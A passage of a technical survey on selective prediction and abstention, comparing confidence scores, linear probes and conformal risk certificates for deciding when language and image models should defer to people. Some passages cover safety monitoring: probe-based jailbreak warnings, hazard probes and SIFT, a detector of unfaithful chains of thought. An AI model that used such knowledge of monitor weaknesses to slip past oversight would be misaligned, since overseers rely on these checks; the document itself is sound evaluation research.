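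Finally, several calibration cases may come from the same source. The hospital's 600 kept reports might be six reports from each of 100 patients. If the model is always either right or wrong about all six of a patient's reports, 6 errors among 600 reports amount to 1 error among 100 patients. The 95% upper bound for a single threshold fixed in advance is then 4.7% instead of 1.96%. The same problem arises with an agent's actions within one task, or with many rewordings of one question. Counting each patient or task once gives a valid bound.

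### Early exit with linear probes

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, use probes to save computation. A language model often writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For example, when Ashok and May asked Llama-3.1-8B whether cells called osteoclasts deposit or resorb bone, it wrote two sentences about the cells and then answered that they resorb it. The researchers wanted to know whether a probe could predict that answer before the model wrote anything.

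A linear probe was trained to predict the model's eventual answer from the activation at the last token of the question, at layer 18 of 32. If the probe's confidence is above a threshold, the system returns the probe's prediction and the model doesn't write anything. Otherwise the model reasons and answers as usual. This is a selective classifier with the probe as the predictor and the full model as the expert.

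Ashok and May tested the system on 27 datasets, covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxic language and fact checking. It cut the number of model runs by 65% on average, but by only 4.7% on one dataset. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.46 percentage points, and fell by at most 1.34 points. Ashok and May say it rose because the probe tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model would have got wrong, so some of the probe's mistakes turned wrong answers into right ones.

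These are measurements on test data and don't depend on any theorem. But Ashok and May also say that the probe makes a prediction only when there is a provable guarantee on its error. They cite a theorem about prediction sets from conformal prediction, the field that conformal risk control grew out of.

A prediction set is a list of labels that should include the true one. The method gives each validation case the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the true label. It then takes as its cut-off the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, among the n validation scores in increasing order. With 199 cases and α = 10%, this is the 180th. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the cases are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so

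Pr(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

Papers on prediction sets call this probability coverage, which is different from the share of cases the system decides itself. When a set contains several labels, a system that has to give one answer would defer the case. The theorem doesn't limit the error rate on the remaining cases, as two invented systems show. Each handles 100 cases with two possible labels.

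| System | One label, right | One label, wrong | Both labels | Sets with the true label | Cases decided | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| B | 30 | 10 | 60 | 90% | 40% | 25% |

Both systems meet the 90% guarantee, but a quarter of System B's single answers are wrong. System B meets the guarantee largely because a set with both labels always contains the true one. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, makes the general point that the share of sets containing the true label determines neither how often a system defers nor how often its single answers are wrong.

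The theorem would help in one special case. If the cut-off is below 0.5, a set can include only labels with a probability above 0.5, and two labels can't both meet that condition, so every set has at most one label. An empty set never contains the true label, so meeting the 90% guarantee would require a correct single answer in at least 90% of all cases, and at most 10% of the single answers would be wrong. But the probe would have to be at least 90% accurate without deferring any cases. Even on the science questions of ARC, one of the datasets where it did well, it matched the model's eventual answer only 88% of the time.

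The system doesn't use this cut-off in any case. In version 1 of the paper, Ashok and May choose the lowest threshold q at which

(validation cases with confidence ≥ q and a right prediction) / (validation cases with confidence ≥ q) ≥ 0.9

This rule constrains the right quantity, since one minus the ratio is the selective risk observed on the validation data. But it leaves no margin for an unlucky validation set and doesn't correct for the number of thresholds searched. Suppose a threshold keeps 200 validation cases and the true accuracy on such cases is 88%. Even if this were the only candidate threshold, the observed accuracy would reach 90% about 23% of the time, and the threshold would pass. The rule allows 20 errors among the 200 cases. Certifying 90% accuracy with 95% confidence would allow at most 12 for a single threshold fixed in advance, or at most 9 for a threshold chosen from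 ten candidates.

The results are consistent with a rule that aims for 90% agreement without guaranteeing it. On the multiple-choice datasets, the probe was confident on 37% of cases on average, and its agreement with the model's eventual answer was usually close to the target. But when Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the model would follow a required data format, agreement fell to 84% in the worst case. One result below 90% doesn't prove that the true rate is below 90%, especially when the probe is confident on few cases.

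The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on probes reduced jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into breaking its safety rules, by 91%. It also still claims "provable bounds on the estimation error of our probes", but the threshold rule in version 1 doesn't support such a bound. To support one, the rule would have to use a confidence bound corrected for the number of thresholds, or test the chosen threshold on new data.

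Zwart proposes a similar test on new data. The operator uses one set of cases to choose the thresholds, then a separate audit set to count how often the system commits, defers and makes mistakes. Because the thresholds are already fixed, these counts follow binomial distributions, and the operator can put valid bounds on all of them.

Even with a valid bound, the guarantee would only cover whether the probe agrees with the model, because the probe's labels are the model's own eventual answers. These labels are exact and easy to obtain, but when the model would answer wrongly, a probe that predicts that wrong answer is counted as correct. Ashok and May also tried to train probes to predict when the model's answer would be wrong, but these did little better than chance.

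### Valid certificates from weak scores

A certificate remains valid even if the probe's scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. With such a probe, though, a threshold would qualify only if the hospital's model were accurate enough to meet the target without deferring any reports. Similarly, the alarm threshold based on 59 harmless requests would be valid even for a hazard probe that never detects a harmful request.

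Shen gives an example using confidence that a model states in words. Eleven small language models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. For each model on each dataset, Shen used 200 labelled questions to look for a threshold with a selective risk of at most 20%, at 95% statistical confidence and with a correction for the number of thresholds tested.

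Only 3 of the 22 combinations received a certificate:

| Model and questions | Error without deferral | AUROC | Coverage | Error on kept test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 8.2% | 0.655 | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 12.1% | 0.579 | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 0.629 | 43.6% | 14.2% |

All three kept the error on the test questions well below 20%. On ARC, though, the confidence score contributed very little. Both Qwen models were already accurate enough to meet the limit without deferring, and the thresholds let them answer nearly every question. Deferral brought a model from above the limit to below it only on TruthfulQA, where the model had to pass more than half of the questions to a person.

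The small calibration sets also made certificates hard to get. With 20 candidate thresholds, a model that keeps all 200 questions can make at most 24 errors, or 12%, and still receive a certificate for a 20% limit. This may explain why Gemma3-12B received none on ARC, although it was wrong on only 10.8% of the test questions. For a 10% limit, the maximum is 8 errors, or 4%. No combination received a certificate for this limit, and the best model's error rate on ARC was about twice that maximum. With 2,000 calibration questions, a model could be wrong on about 8% and still receive a certificate for the 10% limit, so more labels would help an accurate model even if its confidence score remained weak.

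Shen's certificates also apply only to the dataset they were computed on. When Shen used thresholds from ARC on TruthfulQA without recalibrating the scores, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

Reading activations doesn't guarantee high coverage either. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) detects unfaithful chains of thought, meaning written reasoning that didn't actually produce the model's answer. SIFT is more complex than a linear probe. It measures how the hidden states change from layer to layer and from one reasoning step to the next, and a neural network turns these measurements into a verdict. A separate score measures how closely the case resembles the training data, and SIFT gives no verdict if this score is too low.

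Without abstention, about 32% of the verdicts were wrong. The error rate fell as SIFT declined more cases:

| Coverage | 100% | 85% | 65% | 45% | 25% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 32.1% | 33.5% | 27.8% | 20.3% | 6.3% | 0% |

Declining the 15% of cases that least resembled the training data slightly raised the error rate, so unfamiliar cases weren't always the ones SIFT got wrong. With the error limit set at 25%, the certified threshold had an upper bound of 24.9% on the error rate and declined about half the cases. Mohammad and colleagues had aimed for at least 60% coverage at this limit, but reached 60% only by raising the limit to 30%. An overseer relying on the certified verdicts would have to review about half of all cases and accept that up to a quarter of the remaining verdicts might be wrong.

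The certificate is weaker than those based on exact binomial bounds. Mohammad and colleagues use a normal approximation that becomes accurate only as the calibration set grows. Its safety margin is proportional to √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed error rate among n kept cases. With no observed errors, the margin is zero and the upper bound on the error rate is 0%, even when n is small. The exact 95% bound for 100 kept cases with no errors is 3%.

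The cases aren't independent either. The study's 14,996 chains of thought come from only 750 questions, each in ten variants and with two models. Mohammad and colleagues account for this in their confidence intervals, but the formula for the certificate treats every chain of thought as independent. Since the bound is only 0.1 percentage points below the limit, even a small correction for related cases could push it over, and SIFT would then have to decline more cases to be certified. The labels are also approximate, because nobody can directly observe whether a chain of thought is faithful. Some come from experiments that plant a decisive hint in the question and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

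## How much error does abstention remove on image and text tasks?

For a given error target, coverage depends on how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The scores that take the least compute come from the model's own output, such as the probability of its top answer. Others need extra training or a second pass through the model. A correctness probe is worth adding only if it ranks answers better than these scores.

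### Image classifiers from 2017 to 2019

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten categories), CIFAR-100 (a hundred) and ImageNet (a thousand). Their score was the top softmax probability. Softmax turns a network's raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one. They allowed each guarantee a 0.1% chance of failing.

The table gives the share of held-out images that the system classified itself at each error target. Top-5 scoring counts an answer as right if the true category is among the five most probable. A dash marks a target with no reported result.

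| Error target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, top answer | ImageNet, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | – | – | 38.1% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% | 59.4% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% | 88.5% |
| 10% | – | 59.5% | 65.0% | – |

Without deferral, the CIFAR-10 classifier was wrong on 6.5% of images. Reducing its error rate to 1% required deferring on about a fifth of images. On ImageNet, with a 2% error target, coverage was almost 60% under top-5 scoring, but only 26% when the top answer had to be right.

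Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried Monte Carlo dropout, a score that takes more computation than softmax probability. The network runs many times on the same image, each time with some randomly chosen units switched off, and a large variance in the output for the top category is taken as a sign of doubt. On both CIFAR datasets, the risk-coverage curves for Monte Carlo dropout and softmax probability were nearly identical. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate for the top answer was 10% with softmax probability and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout.

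Both scores come from a network trained to classify every image. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, built the reject option into the training. Their network has three outputs: a prediction, a selection score between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary prediction that serves only during training. For a target coverage c, training minimizes

½ · [selective risk + 32 · max(0, c − coverage)²] + ½ · [average loss of the auxiliary predictions]

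The selective risk weights each image's loss by its selection score, so the network can lower this risk by giving low scores to images it gets wrong. The squared term penalizes coverage below c. The auxiliary prediction includes every image. Without it, the network would focus on a fraction c of the images before learning useful features, and might choose the wrong ones.

| Coverage on CIFAR-10 | Error, softmax probability | Error, SelectiveNet |
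|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

The test set has 10,000 images, so the ordinary classifier makes 679 errors. If it defers the 2,000 images with the lowest softmax probability, about 84 errors remain among the other 8,000. SelectiveNet leaves about 69, but it needs a new training run for each coverage target, while the softmax score needs no extra training. Some of SelectiveNet's advantage may come from better answers rather than better selection, because its training also tunes the predictions to the images it keeps.

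Coverage on new images can differ from the target. A SelectiveNet trained for 75% coverage kept 80% of the test images. An operator can correct this by adjusting the threshold on the selection score until the model keeps the target share of a fresh sample. The sample needs no labels, since coverage doesn't depend on which answers are right. With 1,000 unlabelled cases, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true coverage within 4.3 percentage points of the target with 95% confidence.

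### The gap to a perfect order

A score could at best rank every right answer above every wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy without deferral is a, the accuracy among the kept cases at coverage c would then be

best(c) = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the selective classification gap as best(c) minus the actual accuracy among the kept cases. For the ten radiology reports, a is 70%. At 70% coverage, a perfect order would keep the seven right answers. The probe's order kept six right answers and one wrong one, so the gap is 14 points. The area under the gap across all coverages is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect order, here 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088.

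No real score can always close this gap, because a perfect order may require hindsight. Suppose the model has exactly a 70% chance of being right on every report. No score can then separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and the gap at 70% coverage is 30 points. Let q(x) be the probability that the model's prediction on case x is right. The best score that anyone could compute from x is q(x) itself, and the gap splits into two parts:

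gap(c) = [best(c) − average q over the share c of cases with the highest q] + [average q over the share c of cases with the highest q − average q over the kept cases]

The first bracket is the accuracy that would be lost even with an ideal score. The second is the ranking error, the accuracy lost because the wrong cases are kept when the actual score is used.

Rabanser and Papernot go further and bound the gap by a sum of five terms, each with its own remedies.

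| Source of the gap | Meaning | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | the input doesn't determine the label | repeated or cleaner labels |
| Limited model capacity | the classifier errs where a better one would not | a larger model |
| Ranking error | the score keeps the wrong cases | a score that reorders cases |
| Sampling noise | the evaluation set is finite | more validation data |
| Slack | training stops short of the optimum, or the data shift | adaptation to the new data |

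The printed formula for the capacity term needs a correction. It takes the difference between the probability that the prediction is right and the probability that the label is 1. Suppose 10% of cases have the label 1, the input carries no information about which ones, and the classifier always predicts 1. At 10% coverage, the gap is 90 points. The noise term is 10 points, and the printed capacity term and the ranking error are both zero, so the bound fails. The bound holds if capacity instead means the accuracy that the classifier loses relative to the best possible rule on the kept cases, which is 80 points here.

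With this correction, noise and capacity together equal the whole selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. The five terms therefore add up to an upper limit on the gap, not the gap itself, but they can still show where to look for improvements. Rabanser and Papernot compared two sizes of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU. The area of the gap was 0.107 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for the one with 12 billion. For the smaller model, the area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

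### Recalibration and reordering

Developers often recalibrate overconfident scores. Squaring the scores of the ten radiology reports, or applying any other strictly increasing function, would not change their order. The system would then keep the same cases at every coverage, so the selective risk and the ranking error would stay the same.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception. It divides all of a case's logits by one constant before applying softmax. Suppose one image has the logits 0, −0.5 and −10, and another has 0, −1.3 and −1.3. Their top probabilities are 0.62 and 0.65. Dividing the logits by 2 changes these to 0.56 and 0.49, which reverses their order, because the second image has two plausible alternative classes and both gain probability. This can't happen with only two classes. It also can't happen to a linear probe's score, because the sigmoid takes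 a single sum and dividing that sum by a positive constant preserves the order.

Rabanser and Papernot compared four scores on CIFAR-100, and the figures appear in Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). Calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probability and the observed accuracy. Self-adaptive training revises the labels of uncertain images as the network trains, and the ensemble averages the predictions of five separately trained networks.

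| Score | Calibration error, small network | Gap area, small network | Calibration error, ResNet-18 | Gap area, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error and about 1% of the gap. The ensemble reduced the gap by a quarter but required five times as much computation. Replacing the small network with the larger ResNet-18 helped more than any of the scores.

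Reordering requires information that the top probability doesn't contain, and the network's features are one source of it. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network, a correctness probe, to predict an image classifier's errors from the 512 numbers in ResNet-18's second-to-last layer. They compared the probe's squared error with that of the classifier's own confidence as training went on. The probe gained almost no advantage on CIFAR-10, a clear advantage over softmax probability on CIFAR-100, and a larger one on a collection of car photographs. It gained little over the ensemble's confidence on any of the three datasets.

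Better calibration and better ranking both lower squared error, so these results don't show how much of the advantage would appear in a risk-coverage curve. They do suggest that a probe adds little where the output confidence already ranks well. The area of the gap was only 0.004 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.106 on heavily corrupted versions of the same images.

### Questions about text

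Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages, then tested it on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions. Half of the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, and half came from a different one, such as a collection of questions about news articles. When softmax probability determined which questions the model answered, it could answer 48.2% of them while keeping 80% accuracy on those it answered. A score that ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one would have let it answer 74.9% at the same accuracy.

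The model was overconfident on unfamiliar questions compared with familiar ones, so wrong answers to unfamiliar questions ranked above right answers to familiar ones. Rescaling confidence with a single increasing function can't change that order. Kamath and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict the model's errors from seven features: the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the five highest softmax probabilities. They included questions from a third collection in its training data to expose it to unfamiliar material. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 56.1%. Training on the original collection alone gave 53.7%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the outside data.

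A large language model can also judge its own answer. In self-verification, the system shows the model its answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this with five small models on multiple-choice questions. The system picked the option with the highest average log-probability per token, then used either that value or the self-verification score to decide which answers to keep.

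For Qwen-7B on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, self-verification reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% with the likelihood score to 27.1%. The likelihood score was a weak baseline, since its AUROC was 0.555, close to chance, and the error rate without deferral was 39.8%. On TruthfulQA, the error rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%. Self-verification with the standard prompt also ranked answers on TruthfulQA worse than average likelihood did for three of the five models. TinyLlama's AUROC dropped from 0.562 to 0.363, which means that its wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones.

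Phalod also tried a score that needs no second pass: the sum of the log-probabilities over an option's tokens instead of their average.

| Qwen-7B | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, average likelihood | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge, self-verification | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, summed likelihood | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |
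| TruthfulQA, average likelihood | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA, self-verification | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA, summed likelihood | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |

Summed likelihood also changes which option the system picks, so its lower error rates may come from better answers as well as better ranking. On ARC-Challenge, self-verification had the higher AUROC (0.886 vs. 0.753) and did better at low coverage. On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood was better in every column. Phalod didn't have the models verify the answers picked by summed likelihood, which might have combined the advantages of both methods. Comparing self-verification only with average likelihood would have made it look much more useful than it is.

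Training can make a model better at judging whether its own answers are right. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. Their baseline was the model's self-verification score, recalibrated on 500 questions. They compared it with a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was right. Averaged over two thresholds, the fine-tuned copy raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among all kept answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

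Nearly all of the selector's extra average coverage comes from the higher threshold, 0.85. There, the selector kept about a fifth of the 2,000 questions with an error rate of 11.3%, while the baseline kept only 2. At 0.65, both kept about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the baseline.

Terven and colleagues found that labels helped only when they could change the order of the examples. As a control, they used the same 8,000 labels to refit the baseline score with an increasing function, which recalibrates the score without reordering the examples. The baseline's AUROC stayed at 0.779, and its coverage and error rate hardly changed, while the selector reached an AUROC of 0.852.

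The selector's threshold didn't work on a new question set, though. On NQ-Open, the selector kept only answers it estimated had at least a 65% chance of being right, yet 45.7% of them were wrong. Under the study's scoring rule, which penalizes mistakes more as the threshold rises, abstaining on every question would have scored better. The selector still ranked answers better than the baseline, so better ranking doesn't ensure that an old threshold will suit new questions.

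### When the second opinion is weaker

Output confidence can be hard to beat when the model has been trained for the task. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to read reports of randomized trials and decide whether a given treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. The model made 89 errors on 1,218 test questions, or 7.3%. Keeping only the 80% of answers to which it assigned the highest probability reduced the error rate to 2.6%. A reviewer who checked the other 243 answers would find 64 of the 89 errors.

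The 427 most confident answers contained no errors. If the questions were independent and Li had fixed this cut-off in advance, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 0.7%. The real uncertainty is larger because several questions can come from the same trial.

Li also deferred the least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B, a much larger general model that had no training for this task. Gemma was right on 87.5% of the questions, compared with 92.7% for the small model. The experiment compared deferring by top probability with deferring by a rule learned from validation data.

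| Share deferred | Top probability | Learned rule | Perfect choice of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| 20% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 87.7% | 87.8% | 95.7% |

Li detected no difference between the learned rule and top probability at any of these rates. Compared with no deferral, deferring 10% of the questions gained 8 right answers and deferring 20% lost 12. Li reported no interval for either change, so the small gain could be chance. The larger model was right on only 37 of the questions the small one got wrong, and wrong on 100 that the small one got right. If the validation data contained the same proportion, the learned rule had fewer than 40 useful examples to learn from, so it might miss a pattern even if one exists.

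### Rare errors and unequal costs

The argument about order applies unchanged to an overseer. If a hazard probe ranks harmless requests above harmful ones, rescaling its scores won't let the overseer catch more of the harmful requests with the same number of reviews. The size of the improvements is less likely to carry over, because image and question-answering tasks usually have clear labels, frequent errors and mistakes that all count equally.

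Even short factual answers can be hard to label. Terven and colleagues graded answers by exact match with a list of accepted ones. A person then reviewed a sample with ChatGPT's help and found that 40 of the 62 responses marked as errors were right. The sample wasn't representative, so this isn't the overall rate of grading mistakes. There is more room for disagreement about whether an agent's action was harmful than about whether a trivia answer is correct.

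A larger share of reviews also find an error when errors are frequent. On CIFAR-10, softmax probability flagged 2,000 images for review, of which 595, or about 3 in 10, were misclassified. It flagged 88% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. If those rates stayed the same but only 7 in 10,000 answers were wrong, an overseer would review about 1,500 answers to find 6 errors, or one in every 250 reviews.

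The gap to a perfect order treats all mistakes alike, and Rabanser and Papernot list mistakes of unequal harm as an open problem. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of making a minor wording mistake in one radiology report and a 2% chance of missing a tumour in another. A score that predicts only the chance of error would defer the first report before the second. But if a wording mistake counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed tumour as 100, the expected harms are 0.1 and 2, so the clinician should read the second report.

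## Do probes pick out a model's mistakes better than its output confidence?

In most published comparisons, a probe trained on graded answers picks out a model's mistakes better than the model's output probability when the test questions resemble the training questions. Part of this advantage comes from the graded answers rather than the activations, and much of it can disappear on a new set of questions.

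### The information limit

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives a short proof of what an activation can add. Let O be everything the model has read, A = f(O) the activation, and Y whatever the probe should predict, such as whether the answer is right. Then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing A would improve a prediction of Y when O is already known. It is zero because O determines A. Any rule h that uses the activation can therefore be written as a rule that uses the text, h(f(O)), so the best rule based on O makes no more errors than the best rule based on A.

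The model computes its output probabilities from the final layer's activation at the position where it answers. By the same reasoning, the best rule based on that activation picks out mistakes at least as well as the top probability does. This isn't guaranteed for one token's activation in a middle layer, because later layers also draw on the other tokens.

Both limits apply to the best possible rules, which aren't available in practice. A linear probe fitted to a thousand graded answers could do better or worse than the top probability. It could also do better than a text classifier fitted to the same answers if the model has already put the relevant information into a form the probe can easily use. A fair comparison also requires giving the text classifier the same input as the model. If the hospital's model processes a patient's earlier reports and the text classifier gets only the latest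 one, the probe may do better just because the activations reflect more text.

### Risk and coverage on multiple-choice questions

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with the top softmax probability on nine open models and five sets of 10,000 four-option questions. For each of the 45 combinations of model and question set, the researchers trained and tuned a separate probe on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

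Their main probe combines the top probability with eleven indirect measurements of the activations. One part of each layer, called the MLP, adds a list of numbers to a running total, and the measurements describe how these updates fit together. One measurement is the length of the total divided by the summed lengths of the updates. Two updates of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles give a total of length 5, so the ratio is 5/7, or 0.71. Two equal and opposite updates cancel, so the ratio is 0. For comparison, the researchers also trained a larger network on the raw hidden states of every layer.

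The table shows the AURC of each score, averaged over the nine models. Lower is better.

| Questions | Top probability | Trajectory probe | Raw-activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.211 | 0.165 | 0.166 |
| Reading comprehension (CosmosQA) | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 0.130 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Dialogue replies (HaluDial) | 0.233 | 0.171 | 0.144 |
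| Summaries (HaluSum) | 0.342 | 0.174 | 0.108 |

The trajectory probe beat the top probability in 41 of the 45 combinations, and the raw-activation probe did so in 44. The trajectory probe's largest improvement was on MMLU with Llama-3.2-3B, where it lowered the AURC from 0.505 to 0.287. Gains were largest where the top probability ranked answers worst, and CosmosQA left little room for improvement.

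The trajectory measurements are easier to interpret than raw hidden states. With Qwen2.5-14B on the summary questions, for instance, the probe associated errors with large updates against the running total in the last quarter of the layers. But the raw-activation probe performed better in 35 combinations, where it had the lower AURC.

An operator with a strict error target cares most about the low-coverage end of the curve. When Qwen2.5-72B's answers were ranked by top probability, the error rate spiked there on all five question sets because some of the most confident answers were wrong. With the trajectory probe, the error rate started near zero and stayed low until coverage reached about 50 to 60% of the questions.

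The comparison isn't quite fair, because the top probability used no labels and each probe was trained on 8,000 graded answers. Recalibrating the top probability on those answers with an increasing function wouldn't have helped, since it would leave the cases in the same order. A classifier trained on the probabilities of all four options might have helped. If a small model tends to choose option A on questions it can't answer, such a classifier could learn to give those choices lower confidence without using activations. Eusebi and colleagues didn't test one, so their results don't show how much of the gain required activations.

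### Separating labels from activations

In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same graded answers to train the probes and to fit the baselines, which recalibrated the probability that the model assigned to its whole output. The probes were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and they took both the activations and the output probability as inputs. The study tested six open models on MMLU questions, one-sentence summaries of scientific papers, and tool calls, where the model has to write a correct command for a piece of software.

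Instead of AURC, Subramani and colleagues measured the value of the resulting decisions. A deferred mistake is worth u and a kept right answer is worth 1 − u, and the system keeps an answer if its estimated probability of being right is above u. The score is the share of the best possible value that the system achieves:

EURO(u) = [(1 − u) · right answers kept + u · wrong answers deferred] / [(1 − u) · all right answers + u · all wrong answers]

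For the ten radiology reports in the first section, a threshold of 0.70 keeps six of the seven right answers and defers two of the three wrong ones. EURO is then (0.3 · 6 + 0.7 · 2) / (0.3 · 7 + 0.7 · 3), or 0.76. Deferring all ten reports would score 0.50.

The table gives EURO averaged over all values of u from 0 to 1 and over the six models. For comparison, a constant score of 0.5 would get 0.75 for a model that is right half the time.

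| Score | Exam questions | Tool calls | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Best recalibrated output probability | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Probe on a late layer | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Probe on a 20-number summary of every layer | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

On all three tasks, most of the improvement comes from labels alone. On tool calls, recalibration added 0.25 and activations added another 0.10. On summaries, activations added almost nothing. But much of the benefit from recalibration comes from putting the threshold in the right place, and a hospital already gets that benefit if it chooses its threshold on a calibration set. The additional gain from activations requires information that the output probability doesn't contain.

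This gain was largest when deferring a mistake was worth more than keeping a right answer. Subramani and colleagues split the results for a larger model, Qwen3-30B, by u. When a deferred mistake was worth at most half as much as a kept right answer, the late-layer probe scored 0.943 on tool calls and the best recalibrated probability scored 0.941. When a deferred mistake was worth at least twice as much, the probe scored 0.822 and the probability scored 0.718.

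More labels for recalibration wouldn't have closed the gap. For Gemma-3-12B on tool calls, most of the probes did better with 25 graded answers than recalibration did with 1,000. The late-layer results come from the best layer in the last third of the model, which could slightly overstate how well those probes do, but the probe that summarizes every layer doesn't require choosing one and does about as well.

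### Text in images and video

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on tasks that require reading signs, charts and documents. Their method, latent representation probing, is most accurate when it trains a small network on the hidden states of each layer, picks the five layers that do best on validation data, and takes a majority vote among them.

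Abstention accuracy is the share of cases in which the system either keeps a right answer or withholds a wrong one. Averaged over four benchmarks, the probe's abstention accuracy was 75.0% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 72.7% with Gemma 3 12B, compared with 72.2% and 71.4% for the best other method on each model. These gaps of 2.8 and 1.3 percentage points are smaller than the paper's headline improvement of 7.6% over the best baselines.

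Yao and colleagues don't report coverage, but it can be calculated from the accuracy among kept answers and the effective reliability, which they do report. Effective reliability is the share of cases kept and right minus the share kept and wrong, which equals coverage · (1 − 2 · selective risk). The table compares three methods for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using coverage calculated this way. Each cell gives coverage, then selective risk. The judge is a vision-language model fine-tuned to say whether an answer is right, so it also learns from graded answers.

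| Benchmark | Token probability | Fine-tuned judge | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench v2 (mixed tasks) | 23%, 26.8% | 41%, 24.5% | 41%, 21.9% |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus (charts, maps, web pages) | 56%, 34.9% | 65%, 25.8% | 62%, 22.5% |
| HierText (scenes and documents) | 56%, 35.6% | 51%, 31.1% | 50%, 34.8% |
| EgoTextVQA (video) | 20%, 37.8% | 0%, – | 30%, 32.6% |

Token probability kept a smaller share of answers than the probe, with a higher error rate, on every benchmark except HierText, where the two were close. On OCRBench, the probe and the judge kept the same share of answers, and the probe's error rate was 2.6 points lower. The judge did better on HierText, but on video it withheld nearly all answers. The probe also takes much less compute than a judge, which needs a second full model pass.

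A majority vote gives each system one operating point, so these results don't show how the systems would perform at a stricter error target. The selective risks are far above what most operators would accept. On three of the benchmarks, the best layers were in the middle of the model, roughly layers 15 to 20 in Qwen and 20 to 30 in Gemma. On OCRBench, most layers after the first few worked about equally well.

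### A customer-support system

*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla et al., 2025) describes a probe that the bank Capital One uses in production. When a support agent asks a question, the system retrieves passages from about 8,500 internal documents and Llama 3.1 8B writes an answer. A small recurrent network then processes the activations of the answer's tokens in order, and its output determines whether the agent sees the answer. Specialists graded the answers used to train the network.

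The probe's AUROC was 0.772, compared with 0.663 for a score based on token probabilities. A commercial model that checks an answer against its source text reached 0.590, or 0.634 after fine-tuning.

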